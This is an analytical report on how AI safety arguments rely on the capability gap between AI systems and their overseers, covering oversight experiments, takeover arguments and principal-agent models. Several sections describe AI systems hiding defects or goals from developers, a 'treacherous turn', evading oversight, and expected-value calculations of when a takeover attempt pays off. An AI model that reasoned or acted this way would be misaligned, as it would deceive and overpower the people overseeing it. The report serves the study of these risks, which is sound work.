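# The capability gap between AI systems and their overseers in AI safety arguments

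## What a capability gap is and how to tell whether an argument needs one

AI safety researchers study whether advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Much of their work consists of arguments. A threat argument concludes that an AI system could cause a catastrophe, and a safety argument concludes that a system will not. Both often include a premise that compares the AI's abilities with those of its overseers, such as that the AI is smarter than its developers or that the monitoring software can catch anything the AI might try. This comparison is easy to miss because words like "superhuman" or "sufficiently advanced" often imply it without stating it.

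An overseer is whoever checks and can correct an AI system: a developer, a human reviewer, another AI, or people working with AI tools. The capability gap is the AI's ability at a given task minus the overseer's, so it is negative when the overseer is better. A premise that refers to this gap is a relative capability term. An absolute capability threshold, by contrast, is a fixed level of ability, such as being able to complete a particular task, defined without reference to the overseer.

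Suppose an auditor checks the books of a company whose accountant knows far more about accounting than she does. The accountant's ability to set up a shell company is a threshold, because it doesn't depend on who audits him. Whether he can hide a payment to that company depends on her skill as well as his, and the gap is his skill at hiding entries minus her skill at finding them. Even the gap doesn't determine whether she catches him. If the bank sends its statements straight to her, she can spot the payment without much accounting skill. If she has two days to check ten thousand entries, she may miss even a clumsy fraud, however good she is.

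### Why the gap is not one number

An AI can be far ahead of its overseer at one task and behind at another. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for an international expert review, reports that leading systems achieved gold-medal results on Mathematical Olympiad questions in 2025 but still fail at some seemingly simple tasks.

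The sign of the gap can even change within a single task. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI fact-checker judge the same 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. The AI was right on 87.7% of them. Individual raters averaged 75.1%, and the majority vote of several raters reached 80.6%, so pooling the raters cut the gap from 12.6 points to 7.1. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, measured by how often its repeated attempts agreed, people scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%. Jain and colleagues picked the cut-off from the range where people and AI together scored best, so this result may slightly overstate the raters' lead. Still, the claim that the AI is better at fact-checking than its overseers holds for the full set but not for the sentences where an overseer would be most useful.

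Tools also change the gap. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let weaker overseers supervise stronger AI systems. *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* describes the aim as making the overseer stronger than the system it oversees, which would make the gap negative. An early experiment in *Measuring progress on scalable oversight for large language models* had encouraging results. People who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant answered questions better than the assistant did alone and better than they did unaided.

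Later results are more mixed. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 safety-related questions. Panels of three unaided raters got 62.5% right and the AI 65.3%. The researchers had screened out material that a model found easy, so this near-tie is weak evidence about AI in general. The panels and the AI made different mistakes, as only the panels were right on 12.7% of the questions and only the AI on 15.5%. Under one form of help, an AI split each question into smaller ones, offered answers where it was confident, and left the rest to the rater. Panels with this help scored 64.5%, but on the questions that the AI got wrong on its own, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues do not present these comparisons between conditions as proof that the help caused the fall. If it did, a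 tool can narrow the average gap while widening it on the questions where the overseer is supposed to correct the AI.

The kind of help also matters. Jain and colleagues found that raters who saw the AI's verdict and its confidence relied on them too much, while raters who saw only search results and evidence did better. As the raters gained practice, though, even the evidence stopped helping them.

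A claim about "the" gap is incomplete unless it specifies the task, the overseer, and what the overseer has to work with. The task needs particular care because the AI and the overseer often do different things. For example, the AI may write a program while the overseer looks for its flaws. Attempts to measure gaps have to allow for this difference, so *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* scores its players' skill at oversight separately from their general intelligence.

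### Garrabrant's robustness to scale

Garrabrant (2018) gave an early and influential statement of the idea in *Robustness to Scale*, a post about what happens to a proposed AI design when the abilities of its parts change. He distinguishes three properties a design might have.

A design is robust to scaling up if it doesn't depend on the AI being too weak to cause trouble. For example, developers might restrict an AI so that its best way of doing its job has a side effect they like. A more capable AI may find a way around the restrictions, and the side effect would then disappear.

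A design is robust to scaling down if it doesn't depend on the AI being powerful enough. Garrabrant's example is a system that predicts what people would approve of and acts accordingly. It takes only approved actions if its predictions are perfect, but if they are poor and many predicted people are stacked on top of one another, the errors can multiply until the system pursues something close to random.

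A design is robust to relative scale if it doesn't depend on its parts being about equally capable. Garrabrant gives the example of an AI in which one part suggests plans and another checks them for problems. If the suggesting part becomes much more capable than the checking part, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. This can happen because the suggester searches for plans that will pass, and a plan can pass either because it is good or because the checker misses its faults. A wider search turns up more of these faulty plans, and a checker that hasn't improved can't tell them from good ones.

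In this report's terms, the first two properties concern absolute thresholds (a ceiling the AI must stay under and a floor it must reach). Only robustness to relative scale concerns the gap.

One reader, adamShimi, questioned in a comment on the post whether it belongs beside the other two, arguing that there is no general reason to expect the parts to differ much in power, especially when developers train both by the same approach. The objection is fair for two parts with similar jobs but weaker where the jobs differ, as suggesting and checking do, because the same training can improve one skill faster than another. It gives no reason to expect a small gap when the checker is a person, because nobody is training that person alongside the AI.

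### Three roles for the gap

Arguments use the gap in at least three ways, and it helps to keep them apart because the remedies differ.

In some arguments, the AI hides something from an overseer who looks for it and fails to find it. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes how this situation might arise. Programmers who discover a defect in a system's objective will want to repair it. A system that knows this has an incentive to hide the defect, because its present objective is unlikely to be achieved once the programmers have replaced it. This incentive explains why the AI would try to hide the defect. Concluding that it would succeed requires a further premise about how good the AI is at hiding the defect and how good the programmers are at finding it.

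In other arguments, the overseer cannot evaluate the AI's work, even if the AI is hiding nothing. Given a long proof or a complicated program, the overseer can't tell whether it is good or merely looks good. If training rewards whatever the overseer approves of, the AI learns to produce work that looks good. OpenAI's *Weak to strong generalization* treats this as a core challenge for future systems, because people will have to supervise AI much smarter than they are.

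In a third group of arguments, the AI overpowers everyone who would stop it. The overseer may see exactly what is happening and still be unable to prevent it. These arguments compare the AI with a much wider group, including governments, companies, and any tools they can use. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, note that people usually describe loss of control as a battle like this, which the AIs win because they are more capable.

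A single argument can use more than one of these. If an AI might hide its aims during training and overpower its opponents afterwards, there are two gaps to check, at different tasks and against different people. Better lie detection would help with the first but do little about the second.

### A test with three settings

The test used in the following sections is to hold an argument's other premises fixed and check whether its conclusion still follows when the gap is negative, zero, and very large. The test was devised for this report to compare the arguments and does not come from the literature. If the conclusion follows in all three cases, the argument does not depend on the gap. If a threat argument's conclusion follows only when the gap is large, or a safety argument's only when it is negative or zero, the argument does depend on the gap.

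Either a stronger AI or a weaker overseer widens the gap, but the test varies only the overseer. A stronger AI may also cross some absolute threshold, such as being able to copy itself to another computer, and the conclusion may then change for reasons unconnected with the overseer.

A short argument that OpenAI published in 2023 makes a good trial. It concerns methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI's answers and training pushes the AI towards answers that they rate highly. Laid out in steps, with the overseer named in general terms, it runs roughly as follows:

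1. Current methods for aligning AI work only if the overseer can reliably supervise it.
2. An overseer cannot reliably supervise an AI much smarter than itself.
3. Superintelligent AI will be much smarter than its overseers, who will be people.
4. So current methods will not work for superintelligent AI.

Under premise 3, the gap is very large, and the conclusion follows. If we replace the people with an overseer at least as capable as the AI, premise 2 no longer applies and nothing follows about whether the methods work, so the argument needs a capability gap.

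That is a result about the argument, and the conclusion might still be true for another reason. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an online encyclopedia entry, gives cases in which oversight fails even though the overseer is smarter than the AI. In one, an AI solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and hands over only part of its answer. The overseer wants to reward partial answers that belong to some full solution. It can solve the puzzle itself, but most of its solutions won't match the AI's partial answer, so it can't tell whether that answer belongs to a full solution. In another, the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages but can't tell which pictures contain one. It must give them all the same score, so the AI has no incentive to leave the messages out.

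The problem in both cases is that the AI knows something about how it produced the work that the overseer doesn't. If we replace premise 2 with this claim, the conclusion still follows when the capability gap is zero or negative, but only for work of this kind.

The Sudoku case also suggests that premise 2 is too strong. If the AI hands over the completed grid, anyone can check it in a minute or two, however much better the AI is at Sudoku. The cat pictures are harder to check, because someone can prove that a picture is bad by revealing its hidden message, but there is no comparably short proof that a picture is clean. How far people can supervise a smarter AI therefore depends on the task as well as on the capability gap.

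### What a rewritten argument can do with the gap

Someone who doubts the comparison can try to rebuild the argument by removing the relative capability term, replacing it with an absolute threshold, applying it to a different pair, or replacing it with a premise about information or attention.

Removal is the most demanding because the new argument has to work at all three settings, and no other premise about ability can replace the one removed. Taylor and colleagues apply a similar standard to safety research when they call a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the AI not knowing a discoverable fact or being unable to think of a strategy. Researchers disagree about whether a design has to work however large the gap is.

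An argument with an absolute threshold assumes that an AI is "capable of doing X" instead of "more capable than its overseers". *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a mathematical threat argument of this type. Its model has a designer, an AI and an environment. The designer's real preferences are too complicated to write down, so the AI pursues an approximation that scores outcomes regardless of how they came about. Under the paper's stated conditions, an AI capable enough to find the best strategy for the approximation tends to cause a catastrophe, unless the designer has supplied a prohibitive amount of information about the real preferences. An AI that acts at random does no great harm. The model has no overseer, and therefore no capability gap. But the result assumes that nobody corrects the objective along the way. Anyone who applies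 it to real developers has to explain why they wouldn't step in, and the explanation may well be that the AI is too capable for them to stop, which would reintroduce a capability gap.

Safety arguments use thresholds too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a sample claim that a system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it, which doesn't depend on the overseer's ability. A second sample claim is that the system could cause serious harm but restrictions prevent it. This claim depends on how good the AI is at getting around the restrictions compared with how good people are at maintaining them.

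Some apparent capability thresholds are really comparisons between an AI and its overseers. According to the expert review described in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*, loss of control may occur if systems develop abilities that include carrying out long-term plans and evading oversight. Long-term planning could be a threshold, but evading oversight can't be, because an AI that gets past a tired reviewer may fail against a careful one.

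An argument can move the capability gap by comparing a different pair. Barak and Edelman do this when they argue that the relevant contest is between people with AI tools built for short-term tasks, such as writing code, and an AI that makes its own long-term plans, rather than between people and AI. They imagine two rival firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other staffed entirely by AI. Their conclusion still depends on a claim about a gap, that the all-AI firm would have no great advantage at long-term strategy, and it can be challenged on that point.

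The remaining option is a premise about what the overseer can see, as in the Sudoku case, or about how much the overseer can look at. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives an example of the second kind. It examines a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a particular system is safe enough in a particular setting, and objects to the reliance on human oversight. AI systems can act faster than human employees and at greater scale, and may produce more than people can realistically review. This objection would stand even if the reviewers were better than the AI at judging any single piece of work. The objection still involves a comparison between the AI's output and the reviewers' hours, but hiring more reviewers would change that comparison much more than hiring cleverer ones.

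## Takeover arguments that assume the AI is more capable than humanity

In the best-known threat arguments, an AI takes control of the world and no one is able to stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic version in *Superintelligence* (2014). The computer scientist Stuart Russell called its central worry the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). Gorillas are stronger than people, yet their survival depends on what people decide, because people are more intelligent. If people build machines more intelligent than themselves, human survival may likewise depend on what the machines decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building such a machine with methods like today's would cause human extinction. *The Problem* (2025), a shorter introduction that their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute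 (MIRI) wrote independently of the book, sets out many of the steps in the argument.

### The argument premise by premise

These versions differ in emphasis but share roughly the following argument. The brackets mark where the argument uses the capability gap and who the AI's opponents are.

1. Someone will build an AI far more capable than people at strategy, science and persuasion. (Gap between the AI and individual people.)
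2. The AI will pursue long-term goals. (No gap.)
3. Its developers will fail to give it the goals they intended. (Gap in part, between the AI and the people who train it.)
4. Gaining power would help the AI achieve almost any goal. (No gap as it stands.)
5. The AI will behave well until it can win, and its developers will not see through it. (Gap between the AI and one company.)
6. At some point the AI will be able to take over the world against all opposition. (Gap between the AI and the whole of humanity, with its governments, tools and other AI systems.)
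7. An AI in that position will serve its own goals better by taking over than by cooperating. (Gap carried over from premise 6.)
8. So the AI will take over.

One argument for premise 3 is that people can't supervise an AI much smarter than themselves, and only this argument depends on the capability gap. MIRI also argues that training shapes what an AI does without fixing what it aims at, much as evolution gave people a taste for sugar instead of a concern for nutrition. This second argument would apply to an AI of any ability.

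Premise 5 is what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. Taylor and colleagues describe an AI's incentive to hide its goals. An AI with that incentive cooperates while it is weak and tries to take over once it can win, so its developers learn little from its good behaviour in tests. It doesn't take great ability to think of this plan, and MIRI points out that even relatively unintelligent people manage to lie low until they have a chance to seize power. MIRI adds that you can't learn whether someone would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Overseers just as clever as the AI would have the same problem, unless they could fool it with a fake opportunity to seize power. Their ability to do that depends on the capability gap, and MIRI expects attempts to deceive a superintelligence to fail.

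The ability in premise 6 is a decisive strategic advantage. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) quotes Bostrom's definition of this as an advantage "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This requires a much larger gap than the one in premise 1, because an AI could be better than any single person at every task and still lose to eight billion people with armies, power switches and AI systems of their own.

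Takeover arguments often don't make clear that they compare the AI with humanity rather than with its overseers. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, found 14 lines of argument from 12 speakers in which a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity. Its summary of them begins with AI systems becoming "vastly more capable" but doesn't specify than whom. Only six of the 14, from four speakers, included an explicit argument that the intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable.

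MIRI does try to get from the first comparison to the second. It asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed and so fit about two hundred years of work into each week. MIRI argues that such a nation would beat the rest of the world for the same reason that a modern army would beat an 11th-century one. It concedes that experiments take time, so technology wouldn't advance ten thousand times faster, but replies that fast thinkers would plan around slow tests, as designers of space probes already do. The reply is reasonable, but its strength depends on how much of the work of winning a conflict is thinking, and MIRI doesn't estimate that.

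### How the gap enters the AI's decision

Premise 7 is about what the AI would choose. In an earlier post, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith treats this as a choice between the AI's favourite takeover plan and the best option that involves no takeover. Five things matter: how much the AI values that peaceful option, how much it values having taken over, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way (lying or killing, for example), how likely the plan is to succeed, and how much it dislikes failing. If the AI weighs these roughly as expected values, it attempts a takeover only if

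p × S + (1 − p) × F > C

where p is the probability of success, S the value of succeeding after subtracting whatever the AI dislikes on the way, F the value of failing, and C the value of cooperating. So p has to be greater than (C − F) / (S − F). The gap enters through p, because a plan is more likely to work when the AI is far ahead of everyone who would resist it.

To turn a capability gap into a probability, this example uses an illustrative rating scale for a team game from *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, an essay on what happens when people compete with a more capable machine. On that scale, every 1,500 points of extra rating triple a player's odds of winning. One step is 1,500 points, and success is assumed to be worth 100 to the AI and failure 0. The last two columns show the AI's choice when cooperating is worth 90 and when it is worth 40.

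| AI's position against everyone opposing it | p | Expected value of attempting | Cooperating worth 90 | Cooperating worth 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step behind | 25% | 25 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Level | 50% | 50 | Cooperates | Attempts |
| One step ahead | 75% | 75 | Cooperates | Attempts |
| Two steps ahead | 90% | 90 | Indifferent | Attempts |
| Three steps ahead | 96.4% | 96.4 | Attempts | Attempts |

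An AI that benefits from cooperating will rebel only if its lead is more than two steps, while one that fares badly under cooperation will try even without a lead. The capability gap matters in both cases, but predicting whether an AI will rebel also requires knowing something about what it wants and what its overseers offer it.

The classic takeover argument assumes an enormous capability gap. On Carlsmith's reading, it supposes that the AI can take over very easily and by many different routes. If success is almost certain, the AI can ignore how bad failure would be. If there are many routes, it can pick one that avoids whatever it is reluctant to do. The argument then only requires that the AI prefer a world it controls, even slightly, to its best peaceful option.

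Bostrom's example of an AI that takes over the world to make sure it has made a single paperclip shows how much a takeover argument can depend on the AI being more capable than humanity. Suppose the AI values the paperclip existing at 1 and not existing at 0, and would be 99.5% sure that it exists if it cooperated. Cooperating is then worth 0.995, so the AI would prefer a takeover that can't fail, which is worth 1. But if the takeover has a 1% chance of ending with the AI shut down and the paperclip destroyed, it is worth only 0.99, and cooperating is better.

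Formal models can also assume that the AI is more capable than humanity. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that receives one unit of reward per time step until people shut it down. It values each step's reward at 99% of the previous step's, and people have a 1% chance of shutting it down at every step. Cooperating is then worth about 50 units. Confronting people immediately is worth 99 units minus a one-off penalty, so the AI confronts them if the penalty is below about 49. To keep the analysis simple, Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds, which fixes the capability gap at a very large value, so the gap does not appear as a variable in the formulas.

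The possibility of failure is easy to add back to the model. If a failed attempt ends in immediate shutdown and the attempt itself doesn't reduce the AI's payoff, the AI needs a success probability of at least 50.25 / 99, or about 51%. If the attempt itself reduces the payoff by 20 units, the AI needs about 71%. The far-sighted AI that always rebels in the original model would now cooperate whenever its opponents were more likely than not to win.

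Premise 4 also relies on the capability gap, although it doesn't appear to. The idea that power is useful for almost any goal is called instrumental convergence, and Carlsmith once wrote that power is useful to accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests the idea with agents that maximise expected utility and whose goals are drawn at random. He finds some truth in it, but he also proves that many pairs of options can't be ranked by how much power they give without knowing the agent's goals. For example, a spy agency and a bank offer different kinds of power, and which is worth more depends on what the agent wants to do with it. Instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since they can have both kinds. Premise 4 is therefore most informative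 about an AI's behaviour when premise 6 is already true.

### The argument at a gap of zero

In the test from the previous section, the AI stays as it is while everyone who might resist it is strengthened until the two sides are equally capable. Premise 6 then fails, because an AI with no advantage can't count on beating the world. Premise 5 weakens too, since developers who are as good at detecting deception as the AI is at deceiving will sometimes catch it. The conclusion no longer follows, and the case for it is weaker still if the AI is the less capable side. The classic argument therefore depends on the capability gap between the AI and humanity as a whole.

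What can survive is a weaker claim, that some AIs would try. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon whatever it does has little to lose, so C is close to F and even a small chance of success is enough. Saklakov's model has an awkward consequence here. If the chance of shutdown rises from 1% to 10% per step, cooperating is worth only about 9 units, and a costless attempt becomes worthwhile at a success probability of about 9%. Quicker use of the off switch may also lower that probability, so this is no argument against having one. It does mean that overseers who shut systems down often need to be correspondingly good at stopping the ones that resist. (Level odds of 50% are probably too generous to the AI in any case, because a stalemate in a game is a draw, while a takeover that ends in stalemate has failed.)

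In a comment on Carlsmith's post, Matthew Barnett argued that a takeover could be possible and even easy without being rational, because war is wasteful and an AI that doesn't share human values could earn wealth lawfully by selling its work. He added that as takeover gets easier, its benefits relative to compromise may shrink. In terms of the inequality, a larger capability gap may raise C as well as p. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes the related point that disempowering humanity has expected costs as well as benefits for an AI, though it still takes the case for a takeover seriously.

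Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the costs Barnett describes amount to denying that takeover would be very easy and very likely to succeed, so Barnett was really disputing the size of the gap. That seems right about the risk of losing a war but less so about the wealth available without one. MIRI answers more directly that trade protects the weaker partner only while the stronger one gains more from trading than from overpowering it, and that people did not keep trading with horses once they had cars. If that is correct, C stops rising at some point while p continues towards 1. But this is a claim about what humans would still have to offer, and the size of the gap alone doesn't establish it.

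### Carlsmith's threshold and Bostrom's comparison

The argument depends less on an extreme gap if it starts from a more modest kind of AI. *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) starts from systems with "advanced capability", meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. These systems can also make plans and understand what power would do for them.

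The report then argues that it will become feasible to build such systems, and that people will have strong incentives to do so. It also argues that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy. According to the report, some deployed systems will seek power on a damaging scale. Their efforts will add up until humanity has permanently lost control, which the report counts as an existential catastrophe.

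The definition of advanced capability refers to people, but it is closer to an absolute threshold than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage is, because the best human engineers in today's world are a fixed standard. A system that meets this standard would still meet it if every company installed far better defences next year. Those defences could quickly eliminate a decisive strategic advantage, which is measured against whatever the rest of the world can do at the time.

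The comparison with humanity returns later in Carlsmith's report, though, because whether many separate grabs for power add up to permanent disempowerment depends on how well people can notice and correct them. His argument still depends on the capability gap, but he makes it a separate premise that readers can assign a probability, which is better than leaving it implicit in the word "superintelligence". He has since said that the report was "somewhat guilty" of passing too quickly over the trade-offs an AI would face.

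*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that superhuman cognitive performance doesn't establish existential danger by itself, because the danger also depends on what a system can act on and whether safeguards hold. It also argues that broad superiority isn't necessary, since a specialised system in wide use could do great damage. An absolute threshold on test scores would therefore miss some dangerous systems and include some harmless ones.

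### Whether greater intelligence is enough to win

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether greater intelligence leads to greater power. She argues that more intelligent people do only slightly better than others, citing estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average and noting that elected politicians are only slightly smarter than their voters. Power also comes from money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty, and an AI may start without any of these.

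Her deeper point is that human power comes from accumulated knowledge and cooperation among huge numbers of people. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician. So we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than one person to match what a society can do. This objection directly challenges the step from premise 1 to premise 6, and it seems to succeed for an AI that is only somewhat superhuman.

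Defenders of the classic argument can reply that humans are all much alike, so differences among them are weak evidence about an AI far outside the human range. Grace doubts that the human range is so narrow. In chess, the best and worst players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while by rough estimates an amateur is only 400 to 2,800 points above someone who moves at random. This is fair evidence that human differences are large, but it doesn't show how far a machine can surpass the best players. Russell, whom MIRI quotes, uses chess to support the other side, because programs on a laptop now beat every human player.

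How well the chess analogy applies to the real world depends on headroom, Grace's term for room to improve on human performance. Noughts and crosses has none, and an AI may not be able to predict chaotic systems such as the weather much further ahead than people can. She guesses that the tasks that matter have a lot of headroom but considers the question open.

MIRI's nation of fast scientists is a better reply, since it accepts Grace's point and supplies a whole society's worth of thinking. But the AI now wins through speed and numbers, so the argument's defenders have to show how much AI labour there will be and who will direct it. Grace raises this question. A set of systems that together slightly surpass von Neumann probably can't take over the world, but one equal to a million human civilisations probably can.

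Grace also thinks, like Barak and Edelman, that AI should be compared with people who have AI tools. An AI that makes art would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who had AI tools too. If people always have tools about as good as the most capable independent AI, the gap may stay small on important tasks, where the inconvenience of using a separate tool matters less. The argument's weakness, which Grace acknowledges, is that some abilities may not be available as tools, for example if training systems to have them also produces agents.

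Some philosophers think that such objections underestimate a superintelligence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the hope that people could still intervene once a superintelligence exists, by withholding resources or weapons or by switching it off. It replies that the system could manipulate economic systems, use hacking to get what people withheld, or embed itself so deeply in power grids and banking that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption. The first two replies assume the large gap that Grace is asking people to justify. The third doesn't depend on that gap, since a bank may be unable to switch off software that its own engineers understand perfectly because the bank can't operate without it.

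Grace also applies the whole argument to corporations. They pursue goals that don't match humanity's, can do things no individual can, and seek power, yet few people expect them to end the world. This may be because, for example, corporations are made of people who can restrain them. Grace argues that the argument about AI then has to include such explanations among its premises. She accepts that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how one would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

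### Rival AI systems

Premise 6 compares one AI with a world that contains other AIs. Carlsmith notes that somewhat weaker systems will already exist when the first superintelligent AI arrives. Some will be at the same company, where they may have spent months strengthening security and may help monitor the new system. Competitors' systems will be improving too. It isn't clear how much advantage one superintelligence would have over large numbers of fast, easily copied AIs that are only somewhat better than people. Specialisation might further reduce any single system's lead if the best hacker and the best strategist are different systems.

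Carlsmith still finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first such AI would have a decisive advantage if progress were extremely rapid. And rivals help only if they take humanity's side. They might join forces against people, or each might stop following instructions for reasons of its own. In either case the relevant gap is between all the disloyal AIs and people with whatever loyal AIs remain, which could be large even when no single system leads by much. (Takeover by many systems of merely human ability is a separate threat argument, discussed later.)

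AIs that take over together have to share control, so each needs a higher chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile. Suppose an AI values sole control at 100, failure at 0 and cooperation with people at 5. Acting alone, it would prefer to attempt a takeover if its chance of success were above 5%. If it needs nine partners with different goals and values its tenth of the world at 10, the chance would have to be above 50%. Partners may raise the chance of success by more than enough to compensate, but anyone arguing for this scenario has to explain why the AIs would make a deal with each other and not with people. Carlsmith's optimism about avoiding a single dominant AI depends on the work of other powerful AIs, which is why he thinks the broader danger will be much harder to avoid.

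### Whether the conclusion is true by definition

Some versions of the argument define intelligence in a way that makes premise 6 unnecessary. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* defines it as the ability to choose what happens despite opposition. Under this definition, building something more intelligent than all humans is the same as giving up control to it, so "there are no extra argument steps necessary".

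The objection is that this definition makes the conclusion true automatically, and so uninformative about any actual machine. An AI that proves theorems and writes software better than anyone is very intelligent in the ordinary sense, but whether it could also get its way against all of humanity is the question at issue, and that can't be settled by a definition. MIRI's definition of superintelligence has a milder form of this problem, because it includes surpassing humans in military capacity.

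A defender can accept this, but must then defend premise 1. If "intelligence" means the ability to prevail, the claim that companies will soon build something more intelligent than humanity is a very strong prediction, and progress on mathematics or coding tests supports it only indirectly. If it means skill at cognitive tasks, the tests are good evidence for premise 1, but premise 6 needs a separate argument. It is a mistake to use the second meaning to establish that superhuman AI is coming and then the first to conclude that it will win.

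The essay also argues, without relying on the definition, that a machine only slightly but consistently better at decisions would still defeat people. Its own scale gives this mixed support. A player one step ahead wins 75% of the time, and the odds of 6,561 to 1 that the essay quotes are for a player eight steps ahead, which is not a slight lead. A one-step lead does become formidable over many contests, because a player with a 75% chance of winning each one has a better than 99% chance of winning most of 25. But the player has to survive the losses along the way. An AI that competes for money or influence can lose a round and keep competing, whereas one that attempts a coup and fails may not get a second try.

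## Formal models of delegating to a more capable agent

Most AI systems start out more like employees than the opponents described in takeover arguments, because somebody gives them a job and expects them to do it. Economists have modelled this relationship for decades as one between a principal, who hands over a task, and an agent, who carries it out. The principal-agent problem arises when the agent wants something different and the principal can't see everything it knows or does. A model in which smarter agents served their principals worse would formally support a premise about the capability gap in threat arguments. People disagree about whether economists have produced such a model and what it means if they haven't.

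### Hidden action, hidden information and rents

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes the two standard forms of the principal-agent problem. Under hidden action, or moral hazard, the principal can't observe what the agent does after taking the job, as when an employee shirks. Under hidden information, or adverse selection, the agent knows something beforehand that the principal doesn't, as when a seller knows a used car is defective.

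Their example of hidden action is a gold mine where a find is worth either $2,000 or $500. The chance of the better find is two in three if the miner works hard and one in three if he shirks. The employer sees the find but not the effort. On a fixed wage the miner shirks, and the average find is worth $1,000. A large enough bonus for good finds gets him to work hard, which raises the average to $1,500 before the employer pays the bonus.

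Suppose the miner would want $40 to make up for the extra effort of working hard. Working hard raises his chance of the bonus from one third to two thirds, so the bonus has to be at least $120. With a $120 bonus, he earns $80 on average when he works hard. An employer who could watch him would pay only $40. The other $40 is an agency rent, which is what an agent gains because the principal can't monitor it perfectly.

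Imperfect monitoring doesn't always produce a rent. If the employer could fine the miner $40 after each poor find and pay him $80 after each good one, the miner would still work hard and earn exactly $40 on average. Competition between miners for the job can also push the rent down.

The model leaves out the miner's intelligence. A more intelligent miner might find gold more often, which would be good for the employer. He might also think of planting fool's gold among the finds, but the model can't represent that because his only possible actions in it are working and shirking.

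### Whether smarter agents serve their principals worse

The dispute began with *What failure looks like* (2019), in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described two ways AI could go wrong without a sudden takeover. In one, AI systems become very good at achieving goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, but less good at achieving what people care about, such as preventing crime. People correct the measures for a while, but the systems eventually become too complicated to correct, and people gradually lose their influence over society. In the other, training happens to produce systems that seek influence. These systems behave well because good behaviour earns them influence, until a crisis lets them stop.

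The story about influence-seeking systems depends explicitly on relative capability. Christiano writes that attempts to suppress these systems depend on the suppressor having "some kind of epistemic advantage" over them. The story about measurement depends on the capability gap less directly. Reported crime is a poor measure of crime however capable the police software is, but whether anyone notices and fixes the measure depends on how well people can follow what the software is doing.

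The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that research on agency does not support Christiano's fear, which he understands to be that the losses from delegating would grow so much faster than the benefits that people end up worse off than before. Hanson finds it plausible that losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If you lose a tenth of the value of every task, an AI that makes the tasks ten times as valuable will multiply your losses by ten, but it will also leave you ten times better off.

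Hanson lists many things that make agency problems harder, including hidden actions, noisy outcomes, and agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate, but he doesn't list intelligence. He writes that the research "has not found that smarter agents are more problematic", and that its models typically assume perfectly rational agents yet still produce only modest rents. He asks readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who hires advisers to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He thinks it is far from obvious that the child does worse with cleverer advisers, and he suspects the opposite.

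Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, answered Hanson with examples of real child rulers. Richard III was supposed to protect the young Edward V of England but deposed him and probably had him killed. The ten-year-old king Athitayawong of Ayutthaya reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study agents whom courts and rivals can punish, and that agents betray their principals thoroughly when they can get away with it. Hanson's argument therefore assumes that something will be able to punish AI systems too.

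The examples of child rulers are better evidence for this point about punishment than for one about intelligence. Armstrong himself notes that advisers have deposed plenty of adult monarchs. If the gap in ability were responsible, child rulers should have been deposed more often than adults in similar positions, but nobody in the exchange compared the rates.

Carlier and Davidson, who examined the economic research in 2020, asked Christiano whether his story required unusually high rents. He said that ordinary rents would be enough if AI systems saved them and eventually had more influence than people. Any violent conflict would come after that, and principal-agent models don't cover what agents do with their earnings. On this account, Hanson was objecting to a claim that Christiano wasn't making.

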